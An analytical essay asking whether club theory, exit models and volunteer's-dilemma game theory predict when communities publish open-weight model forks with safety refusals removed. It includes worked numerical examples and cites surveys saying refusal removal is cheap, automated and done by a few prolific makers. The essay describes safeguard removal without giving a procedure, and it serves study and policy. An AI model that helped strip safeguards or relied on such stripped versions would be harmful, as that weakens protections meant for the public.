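# Does the economic theory of clubs predict when communities fork open-weight AI models to remove safety restrictions?

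## Open-weight models, their safety restrictions and what counts as a fork

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually add safety restrictions by training the model to refuse some requests, keeping some material out of its training data, or publishing it under a licence that forbids some uses. Other people then release altered copies, called forks. Many forks exist only to remove or weaken a restriction, and their makers usually call them "uncensored".

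When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that the safety work would hold up to two days of people on the internet trying to remove it. He had not tested this, but the guess has a basis. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that thousands of public language models are versions that someone altered specifically to disable safeguards.

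Licence terms have drawn less protest. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4 both came with licences that restrict their use. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) found that both had some of the most persistent communities on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. With Llama 3, Meta made people accept its terms and give contact details before downloading the model. Users complained at length, and some pointed others to re-uploaded copies of the weights, which let people avoid these requirements without changing the model.

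One kind of rule leads people to make many altered models, another leads them to complain or do nothing, and a third leads them to find a way around it. The economic theory of clubs is a natural candidate for explaining the difference, because it deals with when people join a voluntary group and when a rule they dislike makes them leave.

### What a release puts in other people's hands

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what output it computes from a given input. A large language model has billions of them, and training sets their values. The developer first trains the model to predict text from a very large collection, which is by far the most expensive stage. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to refuse requests. The developer then fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further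 on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a purpose. Fine-tuning turns a base model into a chat model that answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests.

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, meaning train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, while *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the computing needed to remove the model's safety guardrails as negligible. According to the latter, that amount of computing falls below the "significant modification" threshold at which European Union guidelines would give the person who made the change a provider's legal obligations.

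Most open-weight models are not open source, although people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few conditions on users, whereas most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and training code. Outsiders can therefore alter the finished model cheaply but cannot recreate it from scratch.

A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that after release the host of a closed model can monitor and limit its use, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and shut the model down. None of this is possible for a copy that someone has downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm, and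 OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that the company could neither add protections nor withdraw access.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this weakness is not unique to open weights, since researchers have also used fine-tuning to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. The objection is right about the vulnerability, but it matters less for forks because those customers never get a copy of the model. The altered model stays on the developer's machines, and the developer can switch it off.

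Users also value permanence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue among the benefits of open weights. A user who dislikes a restriction in the next release can keep running the last one. Although a release is irreversible, the model can become harder to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when a hosting site deletes a model, casual users face a significant barrier, though motivated ones can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

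### Four kinds of restriction

A trained refusal is the restriction users meet most often. The developer fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests, and the tendency to decline is stored in the weights. Removing it means changing the weights, which requires a copy of them, a little computing power and some skill. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models with their restrictions removed and the people who spread them, the work required a working knowledge of a model's internals before November 2025, and automation has since removed most of that need. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous.

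Some developers also supply separate programs that filter a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone running the model on their own machine can leave these filters off. People have little reason to publish a fork to avoid them, because they are the easiest safeguard to escape.

Developers can also remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data before training begins, so the finished model lacks the knowledge and has no refusal to remove. Anyone who wants the missing ability has to obtain the material and train the model on it. Casper and colleagues interpret the research so far as showing that leaving out whole fields of science or engineering can give a durable safeguard, while filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. Omission differs from "unlearning", in which a developer tries to suppress knowledge the model already has. In *International AI Safety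 Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.

A developer's licence sets legal terms for using a model but doesn't change how the model behaves. Anyone willing to run the legal risk can break those terms without any technical means. Llama 3's licence, for instance, bars commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and requires anyone who releases a fine-tuned derivative to put "Llama 3" in its name. Terms like these also apply to forks, so forking the model doesn't remove them. A company that objects can ignore the licence, negotiate, or use another model. It is also unclear how much notice people take of licences. Choksi and colleagues cite one survey in which only 31% of models on Hugging Face specified a licence. They also report the suspicion that use restrictions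 can amount to "governance theater", which protects the publisher from liability but does little to reduce harm.

The fourth kind comes from the host. Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Its policy does not settle whether this ban covers stripped versions, since a person can remove a model's refusals without designing it for an attack. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October 2026 the company took down one stripped model marketed for offensive hacking but left many similar ones up, without explaining why it treated them differently. Host rules also protect interests that a developer's refusals may not protect. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* gives most weight to consent, including the consent of people whose identities appear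 in the content.

To get around a host's rule, a user has to find another host. When the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment processors, its users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They did not have to alter the models' weights. The case also shows that the pressure behind a host's rule can come from someone other than the host or the developer.

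### What counts as a fork

A software fork occurs when dissatisfied contributors copy a project's source code and start a rival project. Both projects then develop in parallel, and either may fail. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024), a study of forks that followed licence changes, describes a tradition among programmers of avoiding forks wherever possible and cites a count of only 13 software forks before 1998.

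For models, the word "fork" covers much smaller events. A person may modify a downloaded model and keep the result private. That person has not broken away from anyone, and neither the developer nor any researcher who counts forks will ever learn of the modification.

If the same person uploads the result and its purpose was to remove a restriction, it becomes a published stripped version. Other people can then use it, including those who could not have made it. It still need not have a community behind it, as 61% of the makers whom 10a Labs identified had published exactly one. Many stripped versions then reach the public through redistributors, accounts that repackage other people's models to run on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the makers are also redistributors. A repackaged copy widens a model's reach and makes it harder to suppress, but the redistributor has made no new decision about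 the restriction, and some of the largest redistributors convert almost anything that users request. Counting each copy as a fork would therefore count the same act of dissent several times.

Sometimes, though, people move, as in the best-known software case, when most of the community around the office suite OpenOffice left for a fork called LibreOffice and continued its work there. Only this kind of move resembles a club splitting, because people who shared something leave one place for another and continue their common activity there. The Civitai users came close, but they left a host, and the models they took with them were unchanged.

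Users leaving one model for another is weak evidence of a split over safety restrictions, however, because they switch models all the time. Choksi and colleagues collected data on about 1.1 million models published on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024. Discussion of a model lasted 43 days on average and drew about two participants, and activity tended to fall more steeply in larger communities. People who run models on Apple computers, for example, gathered around each new release and abandoned the previous one. Choksi and colleagues compare the pattern to a hostile software fork every 50 days. The comparison is a little misleading, since a hostile fork begins with a dispute and most of these users were simply following the newest model. To show that a club split over a safety restriction, one would need evidence that the restriction led people to leave who would otherwise have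 stayed.

### Who the members could be

Applying club theory requires identifying the club's members, and it is not obvious who they are. The developer makes the model and sets most of the restrictions. Modifiers alter it, redistributors repackage it, hosts decide which models they store, and users run it. These roles overlap, but they carry very different powers.

Most users have no vote on a restriction in any ordinary sense. The developer chooses the training data, the refusals and the licence before the model has any users to consult. After release, outsiders have little to work on together. A programmer who dislikes part of a software project can propose a change to particular lines of code, and others can argue about it, but model weights have no such lines. A developer with computing power available would also rather train a new model than revise an old one. Outside contributions on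 Hugging Face therefore tend to concern documentation. Choksi and colleagues describe communities of users, not developers, whose members ask for help or access and are often grateful for what they get.

A small minority of users do have some voice, meaning a chance to change things from within. One example is Geneformer, a model for analysing gene activity whose makers published both its weights and its training process. It has received substantial technical contributions, and its maintainer answered the requests for code and data that Choksi and colleagues examined.

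Many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a safeguard themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so they choose among the versions that others release. Whether choosing a version without safeguards counts as leaving the club depends on how the club is defined. Someone who switches from Llama 3 to a copy with its safeguards removed still runs Meta's model, probably downloads it from the same site, and can keep reading the same forums. This person has left if the club is Meta's official release and the people gathered around it, but is as much a member as before if the club is the wider circle of hobbyists who follow one model after another on Reddit and Discord.

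### What the theory would have to predict

"Voluntary-exit club theory", which is not an established name in economics, combines two bodies of work. The first is the economics of clubs, which studies goods that members share and can exclude others from using. The second consists of models in which a group makes a decision and dissatisfied members then leave, each taking into account who else is leaving.

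Open weights fit the first of these awkwardly, because a developer who lets everyone download a model can no longer keep anyone from using it. People who leave the community can still lose its updates, shared work, hosting and audience. A useful theory would have to predict which restrictions people will leave over, given how hard it is to leave and what they would lose. It would also have to distinguish between one person uploading an altered file and a community following that person.

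No published study appears to have tested whether club theory predicts model forks. The closest is by Choksi and colleagues, who don't use the theory. They expect that forking models will "likely never provide similar leverage" to what dissenters gain by forking software, because users will move on to something newer before the people behind a fork can organise.

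## When members leave a club, according to economic theory

The economic theory of clubs dates from economist James Buchanan's 1965 article *An Economic Theory of Clubs*. At the time, economists mostly wrote about private goods, such as a sandwich, which only one person can eat, and public goods, such as national defence, which benefits everyone in a country at once. Buchanan was interested in goods between these extremes. In the usual example, people who don't want to pay for their own swimming pool form a club and share one. Each new member reduces what the others pay but makes the pool more crowded. The members have to decide how large a pool to build and how many people to admit, and the Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* explains that each decision depends on the other.

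### The best size for a club

If the size of the pool is fixed, the arithmetic is short. Suppose the pool costs C and s members split the bill equally. Each gets a benefit B from swimming, and each person in the pool imposes a crowding cost of k on every member. A member's net benefit is then

B − ks − C/s

In a club of s members who split a fixed cost C equally, one more member lowers each of the others' fees by about C/s² and reduces each one's benefit by k through crowding. Net benefit per member is highest when these two amounts are equal, so the best size is √(C/k). With C = 100 and k = 1, that is ten members. If the benefit before fees and crowding, B, is 30, each of the ten gains 10. Each member would gain only 5 in a club of five, because the fee rises to 20, and only 5 in a club of twenty, because of the crowding.

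By the same formula, a departure makes the remaining members better off if the club had more than ten members and worse off, sometimes badly, if it had ten or fewer. For example, each member of a club of four gains 1. If one leaves and is not replaced, the other three each lose more than 6 by keeping the pool open, so they have good reason to close it even though the pool itself has not changed.

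This is a simplified version of Buchanan's theory. *James Buchanan* (Marciano, 2021), a history of the idea, shows that Buchanan wanted members to pay different shares, depending on what the club was worth to each, so that nobody would be forced to pay for something they did not want. Buchanan also thought a club could work only if it could keep out people who don't pay, since few would share a cost if they expected to enjoy the result for free. He called his theory one "of optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion", and believed that flexible enough property law could turn even a lighthouse into a club good.

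Buchanan was not trying to explain why people leave. Another economist, Charles Tiebout, came closer to that in 1956, when he argued that people choose between towns by moving to the one whose taxes and services suit them. According to Marciano, Buchanan's article had nothing to do with Tiebout's, and Buchanan disagreed with the importance Tiebout gave to mobility. The formula above also assumes that all members are identical, so it can't represent a rule that some members like and others hate. It does show why the number of other members matters to someone deciding whether to stay.

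### Leaving as a group

Later economists connected Buchanan's clubs to an idea from game theory called the core. An arrangement is in the core if no group of people could leave together, set up on their own and all be better off.

If twenty people share one pool and gain 5 each, but ten of them could leave, build another pool for 100 and gain 10 each, the club of twenty is not in the core. Two clubs of ten are in the core, because no group can give its members more than 10 each.

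This works neatly only when the population divides evenly into clubs of the best size. With 25 people, the most efficient division is into clubs of eight, eight and nine, which gives an average gain of about 9.64. No matter how the members share the fees, the ten who gain least will average less than 10, and they could gain more by leaving together to form their own club. So no arrangement of the 25 is stable if people are free to bargain over fees.

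The core also depends on the cost of starting again. In the example, the leavers could build a second pool for 100, the same as the first. If a second pool cost more than 156, no group could gain by leaving the overcrowded club of twenty, and the club would survive even though all its members would prefer two clubs of ten. A club can therefore keep members it serves poorly because leaving is expensive. The cost of a replacement matters a great deal for AI models because leavers can keep a copy of the weights.

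### The threat of secession

Buchanan addressed leaving more directly in a 1987 article with Roger Faith. They considered a state in which one group holds power and taxes everyone else. The state also provides something useful, which they called "order", whose cost per person falls as more people share it. The governed can secede, taking their territory with them and providing order for themselves. Buchanan and Faith called this "internal exit", because people can leave the state without moving elsewhere.

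Suppose that maintaining order costs 5 per person in the united state, but would cost the minority 12 per person if they seceded. The ruling group can then charge them anything up to just under 12 per person and keep whatever exceeds 5. If it charges more, the minority leaves. The threat of secession therefore caps the charge at what order would cost the minority on their own, but the ruling group can still exploit them below that cap.

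Rota Graziosi (2003), in *The theory of 'Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)*, found an error in this argument. Buchanan and Faith had assumed that people would earn the same income after secession as before, but breaking up a country also breaks up its market, which affects what people earn. If members of the minority would each lose 4 in income by seceding, the ruling group could charge them almost 16 instead of almost 12. The threat of secession is therefore weaker, because leavers lose the benefits of trading with the people they left as well as having to replace what the state provided.

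In Buchanan and Faith's model, nobody secedes, because the ruling group knows exactly how much the minority will tolerate and stops just short of that limit. The threat of secession therefore restrains the rulers even though no secessions occur. Counting forks can likewise miss the effect of the threat to fork, because a developer who expects a restriction to drive people away may never introduce it. The model also leaves out rulers' mistakes about how angry people are or how easily they could manage alone, although such mistakes are a likely reason for real secessions.

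Buchanan saw the threat of leaving as a good thing. According to the Fraser Institute, he thought a government has more reason to govern well if its regions have a right to secede. In a later talk on federalism, Buchanan (1996) treated both internal and external exit as limits on political control over the individual.

### A vote, then free exit

*On exiting after voting* (Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues, 2006) models what happens inside a club after a disputed decision, when each departure may change other members' minds about staying. Neither the core nor the secession model covers this. In the paper's model, members first use some voting procedure to decide a question, such as whether to admit a new member or what public position to take. Once everyone knows the result, each member decides whether to stay or leave. The club cannot force anyone to stay or leave.

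Members care about what the club decides and who else stays. Once they leave, they no longer care about either. Before the club has decided anything, no member wants to leave.

The main results also require an assumption called monotonic preferences, which means that, whatever the club has decided, no member likes to see others leave. Berga and colleagues give the examples of scientific societies that want to grow, political parties that don't want to lose members, and countries that want more signatures on an environmental treaty. A member can still hate the decision enough to leave, but can't be happier in the club because somebody else has left. The assumption holds for a club that is still below its best size, but not for an overcrowded swimming pool.

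With these preferences, one can work out who will leave in steps:

1. Find everyone who would leave even if all the others stayed. They go first.
2. Look at the members who remain, and find everyone who would now rather leave than stay with this smaller group.
3. Repeat until nobody else wants to go.

The exit set is everyone who has left by the time departures stop. In one of the paper's examples, a club of three people admits a newcomer. Each member's total is the sum of the values they place on the other members and the newcomer, and anyone with a total below zero prefers to leave. Member 1 starts with a total of 18, member 2 with 13 and member 3 with −9, so member 3 leaves. The other two each valued member 3 at 15, so member 1's total falls to 3 and member 2's falls to −2. Member 2 then leaves, which reduces member 1's total to −3, and member 1 leaves too. The club loses all three original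 members, although only member 3 preferred to leave at first.

Berga and colleagues prove that everyone in the exit set leaves in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which no member would gain by changing only their own choice. This is because if a member wants to leave even when everyone else stays, losing some of the others can only strengthen that wish. The same reasoning applies at each later step. Berga and colleagues also prove that there is an equilibrium in which the exit set leaves and everyone else stays, whatever procedure the club has for leaving.

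The members don't need to be very sophisticated for this to work. If each person just looks at who is still there and leaves when staying is no longer worthwhile, the same members end up leaving. That makes the idea easier to apply to loose communities, whose members know little about one another.

### Panic

Other outcomes are possible, and in all of them more people leave than need to. Berga and colleagues show this by changing the example slightly. Member 3 still leaves because of the newcomer, but members 1 and 2 would now be content to stay together, with a total of 3 each. Neither would want to stay alone, so if each expects the other to leave, both will go and be worse off than if they had stayed.

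The paper calls this a panic equilibrium. It can happen when people decide privately and at the same time, for instance when each person's membership lapses unless they send the secretary a cheque. The same thing happens in a bank run, where savers withdraw their money mainly because they expect others to.

Panic disappears if members decide one after another and in public. Suppose member 1 chooses first. Member 1 knows that member 2 will see the choice and want to stay if member 1 does, so both stay. Berga and colleagues prove that under monotonic preferences only the exit set leaves, whatever the number of members or the order in which they choose. They suggest that telling members who has left and who has chosen to stay can prevent panic.

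But the proof assumes that each member decides once, in a fixed order, and can work out how everyone later will respond. Most clubs don't meet these conditions. In an online community, departures tend to be public, but decisions to stay usually aren't, because someone who stays has nothing to announce. Members may therefore see others leave without the reassurance of seeing others stay, which the result depends on.

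The predictions are also much weaker if some members are glad to see others go. In another of the paper's examples, two members dislike each other, and each would leave if everybody else stayed. The step-by-step method therefore puts both in the exit set. But once one leaves, the other is willing to stay, so there are two equilibria, and we can't tell from the model which member will go. The order in which members decide can also matter. In a different example, one order leaves a single member in the club and another leaves none.

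Another weakness is that the vote may have no sensible equilibrium when members take later departures into account, as Berga and colleagues found. In their example, a club has four members and one vote is enough to admit a candidate. Member 1 wants to admit one candidate and member 2 wants to admit another. Member 3 leaves if either is admitted, and member 4 also leaves if both are. If nobody is voting for either candidate, member 1 gains by voting for the first. Member 2 then gains by voting for the second, which makes member 1 want to withdraw their vote. Member 2 then wants to do the same, and the cycle repeats. The model is therefore much better at predicting who leaves after a decision than at predicting the decision. This matters less for open-weight models because their users rarely have a vote.

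### A cascade in a club of five

This example shows how the number of members who leave can differ from the number who strongly object. Five people, A to E, belong to a club. Each gets a benefit of 2 from every member who remains, including themselves, so membership is worth 10 to each of them when all five belong. The club adopts a new rule that reduces this value by 12 for A, 9 for B, 7 for C, 3 for D and 0 for E. Leaving is worth 0. The table shows what membership is worth to each person at every step.

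| Members present | Worth of company | A | B | C | D | E | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 10 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | A |
| Four | 8 | gone | −1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | B |
| Three | 6 | gone | gone | −1 | 3 | 6 | C |
| Two | 4 | gone | gone | gone | 1 | 4 | Nobody |

A, B and C leave one after another, and D and E stay. Only A leaves because of the rule alone. B and C dislike it but would have put up with it if A had stayed. A survey taken on the day of the decision would have found only A ready to leave, so it would have underestimated how many members the club would lose.

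The outcome is also very sensitive to small changes. If the rule had cost A slightly less than 10, A would have stayed and so would everyone else. A modest fall in the cost of leaving can likewise take the club from losing nobody to losing a majority of its members. If leaving costs each person more than 2, everyone stays; if it costs between 1 and 2, only A leaves; and if it costs less than 1, all three leave.

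Panic can't occur with these numbers. E loses nothing from the rule and would stay even alone, so D can count on E to stay. If E lost 2.5 from the rule instead, neither D nor E would want to stay alone. They would still be better off staying together, but each might leave for fear that the other would.

The example assumes that the value each person gets from leaving doesn't depend on how many others leave, as in Berga and colleagues' model, where the leavers scatter. If A, B and C could start a new club together without the rule, each would have company worth 6, before counting the cost of setting it up. They might then leave together immediately, without waiting for one another to become unhappy. The core includes this possibility but the exit set does not, so neither is enough on its own to explain how a community splits in two.

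### Why unanimity keeps everyone in

A club that wants to avoid departures altogether could choose its decision rule with that in mind. Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues (2004), in *Stability and Voting by Committees with Exit*, had asked two years earlier which rules would work. They considered a club whose founders choose which candidates to admit and may leave if they dislike the result. They wanted a rule that meets three conditions:

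- No founder can gain by lying about their preferences.
- Nobody who stays would rather leave, and nobody who has left would rather come back.
- A candidate whom every founder likes gets in, and a candidate whom every founder dislikes does not.

Only one rule meets all three. The club admits a candidate when every founder approves, and no founder ever leaves.

The argument is roughly as follows. If honest voting sometimes left a founder outside the club, that founder could do better by pretending to find the candidates unbearable, which would break the first condition. So the rule has to keep all the founders in. But if fewer than all of them could admit a candidate, they might admit one whom another founder really did find unbearable, and that founder would want to leave. Because founders are free to leave, the rule can prevent this only by giving each of them a veto over every candidate,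 and with that veto none of them needs to leave.

The result also applies when the "candidates" are issues on which a party or a religious community has to take a position, such as abortion or the death penalty, so they could also be the rules of a club. Berga and colleagues note that alliances such as NATO tend to require unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement before they admit a new member.

Buchanan also favoured unanimity, but because he thought a decision that everyone accepts makes nobody worse off. Marciano traces this view to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who saw unanimous consent as the only sure protection against unjust taxes. In the 2004 paper, unanimity follows instead from the need to keep people from leaving or lying, whether or not it is fair.

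Requiring unanimity lets one founder block something that all the others badly want. Most clubs don't require it, which Berga and colleagues give as a reason for studying who leaves when a club decides in some other way. The result also depends on everyone being content at the start. If some founders already want to leave, there may be no stable club. In one example with three founders, each wants to be with one of the others and avoid the third, and whoever is in the club, somebody wants to join or leave.

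### Voice and loyalty

In these models, members either put up with a decision or leave. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, adds a third option, voice, which means that people unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can complain. In the model of a vote followed by exit, members have a say only before the decision.

The club of five shows why complaining might work. When A leaves, the others follow or lose company, and the total value of membership to B, C, D and E falls by 16, from 21 to 5. A would have stayed in return for a little more than 2. The others therefore have good reason to soften the rule for A, or compensate A in some other way, if they realise what is about to happen. A complaint gets much of its force from the threat to leave, and A would carry out that threat.

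Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken voice. He had noticed that service on Nigeria's railways stayed poor even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers who cared most about good service would have complained loudest, but they were the first to switch, and the railways could survive losing them because they had public money. In the club of five, A objects most strongly and leaves first, followed by the person with the next strongest objection. When the departures stop, only D and E remain, and the rule hardly bothers them. They are unlikely to repeal it, even though the club has lost more than half its members.

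Loyalty, the third part of Hirschman's theory, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work. If A were loyal enough to accept losing 2 or more by staying, nobody would leave the club of five, and A could keep arguing against the rule from inside. Other members may also listen more to loyal members, because they take a threat to leave seriously when it comes from someone who has put up with a lot.

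Hirschman's account is more realistic than the formal models about what unhappy members do, but it is harder to test. It gives no formula for how many people will leave, and loyalty is difficult to measure before a dispute begins. Members who stay after an unpopular decision may be loyal, may have too much to lose by leaving, or may not have minded much. A researcher would need to know what they said about the decision and what they would have lost by leaving to tell these explanations apart.

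## What the theory predicts when leavers keep a copy of the model

Berga and colleagues assume that people who have left a club no longer care about it, so one can set the value of leaving at zero. This assumption suits a scientific society or a political party but not an open-weight model, because a person who objects to one of the model's restrictions can leave with a copy of the weights.

Someone who leaves with a copy of the model still cares what the developer chose, because they have to do without any knowledge the developer left out and pay to remove any refusals. They also benefit if the developer carries on, because they can download the next release. The theory's assumption about leavers fits customers of a closed model much better, since they lose the model when they leave.

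Berg and Berg (2020), in *Exit, voice, and forking*, treat forking as a third option alongside Hirschman's exit and voice. A group that forks takes a copy of its old institutions and changes them, as British settlers in Australia did with British law. Berg and Berg do not calculate who would leave. The extension of the exit model below is original and uses made-up numbers.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes weights as a club good when a developer gives them only to approved parties under contract. Once anyone can download the weights, leavers can lose only the updates, shared work, hosting and audience that depend on other members.

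### The five members again

In the club of five, each member gets 2 from every member present, and the new rule costs A 12, B 9, C 7, D 3 and E nothing. Suppose that the club now shares an AI model, that the rule is a restriction built into it, and that having the weights is worth 6 to each member. With n members present, someone who stays and bears a burden of r gets

6 + 2n − r

If leavers lose the weights, leaving is still worth 0. A gets 4 by staying and the others get more, so all five stay. Before the club had a model to share, A, B and C left under the same rule.

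Suppose instead that leavers keep the weights, give up 0.5 to remove the restriction, and lose the other members' company. Leaving is now worth 5.5, and A would get only 4 by staying, so A leaves. B would get 7 in the full club but gets only 5 without A, so B leaves too. Without A and B, C's payoff from staying falls from 9 to 5, so C also leaves. D still gets 7 with only E for company, so D and E stay.

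If leavers can also keep the company of the other members, a stripped version is worth 15.5 to anyone who uses it. That is more than the official version is worth to everyone except E, so four of the five switch, including D, who barely minded the restriction. There is no cascade, because one member's switch takes nothing away from the others.

The table shows what each member ends up with.

| What leavers keep | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
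|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 16 | 49 |
| The weights | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 10 | 33.5 |
| The weights and the company | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 16 | 78 |

Letting members leave with the weights but without each other's company makes this club much worse off, and only A gains. *Blockchain Governance* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about blockchains, which are transaction records that many computers maintain together. It gives formulas for when a disputed proposal will split a blockchain's community in two, and finds that a split lowers the community's total payoff. In the club of five, the entire loss comes from members losing each other's company, and it disappears if they can use different versions and stay together. These totals count only the five members, so they leave out anyone harmed by what a stripped version makes easier. They also assume that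 E doesn't mind the others using one.

The value of the weights has no effect on the decision once leavers can keep them, because they have the 6 either way. A member leaves if

burden of the restriction > company lost + cost of removing the restriction

So a developer can't keep people by improving a model they can take with them. It might keep them with later models if it doesn't publish the weights. Suppose the next official version is worth 9 and leavers have only the old weights. A would then get 7 by staying and 5.5 by leaving, and nobody would leave. If the developer does publish the new weights, leavers can download them and lose another 0.5.

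Most hobbyists who switch to a modified model probably keep their ties to the community. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, finds that members depend on one another at several levels of the open AI ecosystem. They can continue to do so whichever version of a model they run. Berg and Berg explain that when a blockchain splits, everyone who held tokens on the old chain has tokens on both new ones, but the value of those tokens depends on who keeps using each chain. A language model, by contrast, works just as well if nobody else runs it. Those most likely to lose ties they depend on are users such as a business that relies on the developer's support, or a maker of modified models whose account the host closes.

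### One published fork serves everyone

So far each leaver has removed the restriction separately. In practice one person can do it, publish the result and let the others download it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, defined a best-shot public good as one where the amount available to everyone is the largest amount any one person provides. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares this to a city with several walls, where only the highest one matters, and shows that only the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does any work while the rest benefit for free.

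Suppose that removing the restriction from the club's model costs 10 instead of 0.5, and that all members keep one another's company. B, C and D would not pay that much. A would, because the restriction costs A 12, and once A publishes the stripped version the other three can use it too. Whether a fork exists therefore depends on the member who most wants the restriction removed. A developer who wants to prevent a fork has to deter A, even though most members would not make one themselves.

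The same logic can leave people without a fork that they would collectively pay for. A, B, C and D together lose 31 from the restriction. If removing it cost 20, they would gain by splitting the cost, but A would not pay it alone, so nobody would make the fork. Hirshleifer found that best-shot goods make this shortfall worse. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* describes experiments in which people also free rode most under best-shot rules, at least when they acted in turn. A business can avoid the problem by paying for a fork and selling access to it. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a stripped version from an established maker, after which other accounts published 73 repackaged copies.

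With enough users, a fork is likely even if each person has only a very small chance of making one. If a model has a million users and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making and publishing a version without the safety restrictions, the expected number of makers is ten. The chance that there are none is 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000. With 10,000 users, the chance of a fork would be only about 10%.

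### Do people decide independently?

That calculation assumes that people decide independently, but they may wait for somebody else to do the work. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Each member of a group would act if nobody else would, but would prefer that another member do it.

*Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) sets out the standard solution. If n identical people decide at the same time, the benefit to each is 1 and the cost of acting is c, then each acts with probability 1 − c^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is c^(n/(n−1)). If c is 0.1, nobody acts 1% of the time in a group of two, 7.7% in a group of ten, and almost 10% in a group of a million, which implies that about one popular model in ten would never get a fork. The expected number of volunteers in a large group is only about 2.3, because each person becomes less likely to act as the group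 grows.

Experiments don't support this. Guha cites several in which somebody in a large group almost always acted, and suggests that some people always volunteer because they assume the worst about everyone else. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports a field experiment in which more than 2,000 online workers could do an extra task to earn their whole team a bonus. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. The task helped to classify hate speech. When the researchers made it clear to other workers that the task had no purpose beyond the money, team size did affect how many volunteered. Makers who think of removing restrictions as a cause may therefore act regardless of how many others could, while people who just want a working copy may wait for someone else to do it.

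Hillenbrand and colleagues also found that workers were more likely to volunteer if they thought a teammate would. If people who make forks behave the same way, one fork might encourage others, and forks would come in clusters.

People also differ in how easily they can do the work. *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* reports that when one member of a group has a lower cost than the rest, the group relies on that member. Something similar seems to happen with stripped versions, since 22 of the makers that 10a Labs identified produced 31% of the originals. A fork of any popular model is therefore more likely while those makers are active, but the supply depends on fewer people than the million users would suggest.

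A more serious problem is an obstacle that affects every user. Suppose that for half of all models each user has a one in 50,000 chance of making a fork, and that for the other half nobody can make one. The average chance is still one in 100,000, but only half the models get a fork, and more users would not change that. The calculation is probably about right for refusals, which many people know how to remove, but it is much less convincing for a restriction that nobody can cheaply undo.

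### What leaving costs

The example used a single figure, 0.5, for the whole cost of removal. In reality, different people bear different costs, and some of these costs recur.

| Cost | Who pays it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The maker | Mostly once |
| Computing to remove the restriction | The maker | Once per release |
| A computer large enough for the model | Every user | Once per computer, plus running costs |
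| Lost quality | Every user | As long as they use the fork |
| Lost updates | Makers and users | At each new release |
| Hosting | The host, or the maker if no host will take the fork | As long as the fork is online |
| Legal risk | Makers, hosts and businesses that use the fork | As long as they share or use it |

Removing safety restrictions takes less skill now that it has been automated, and someone who has learned to do it can often do it again. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a related case, in which a business gets better with practice at adapting a developer's model. That experience ties the business to the developer if it only works on one model, but makes the business harder to keep if it carries over to others. Skill at removing restrictions seems to carry over well, since one maker in 10a Labs' survey covered 72 model families in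 79 days.

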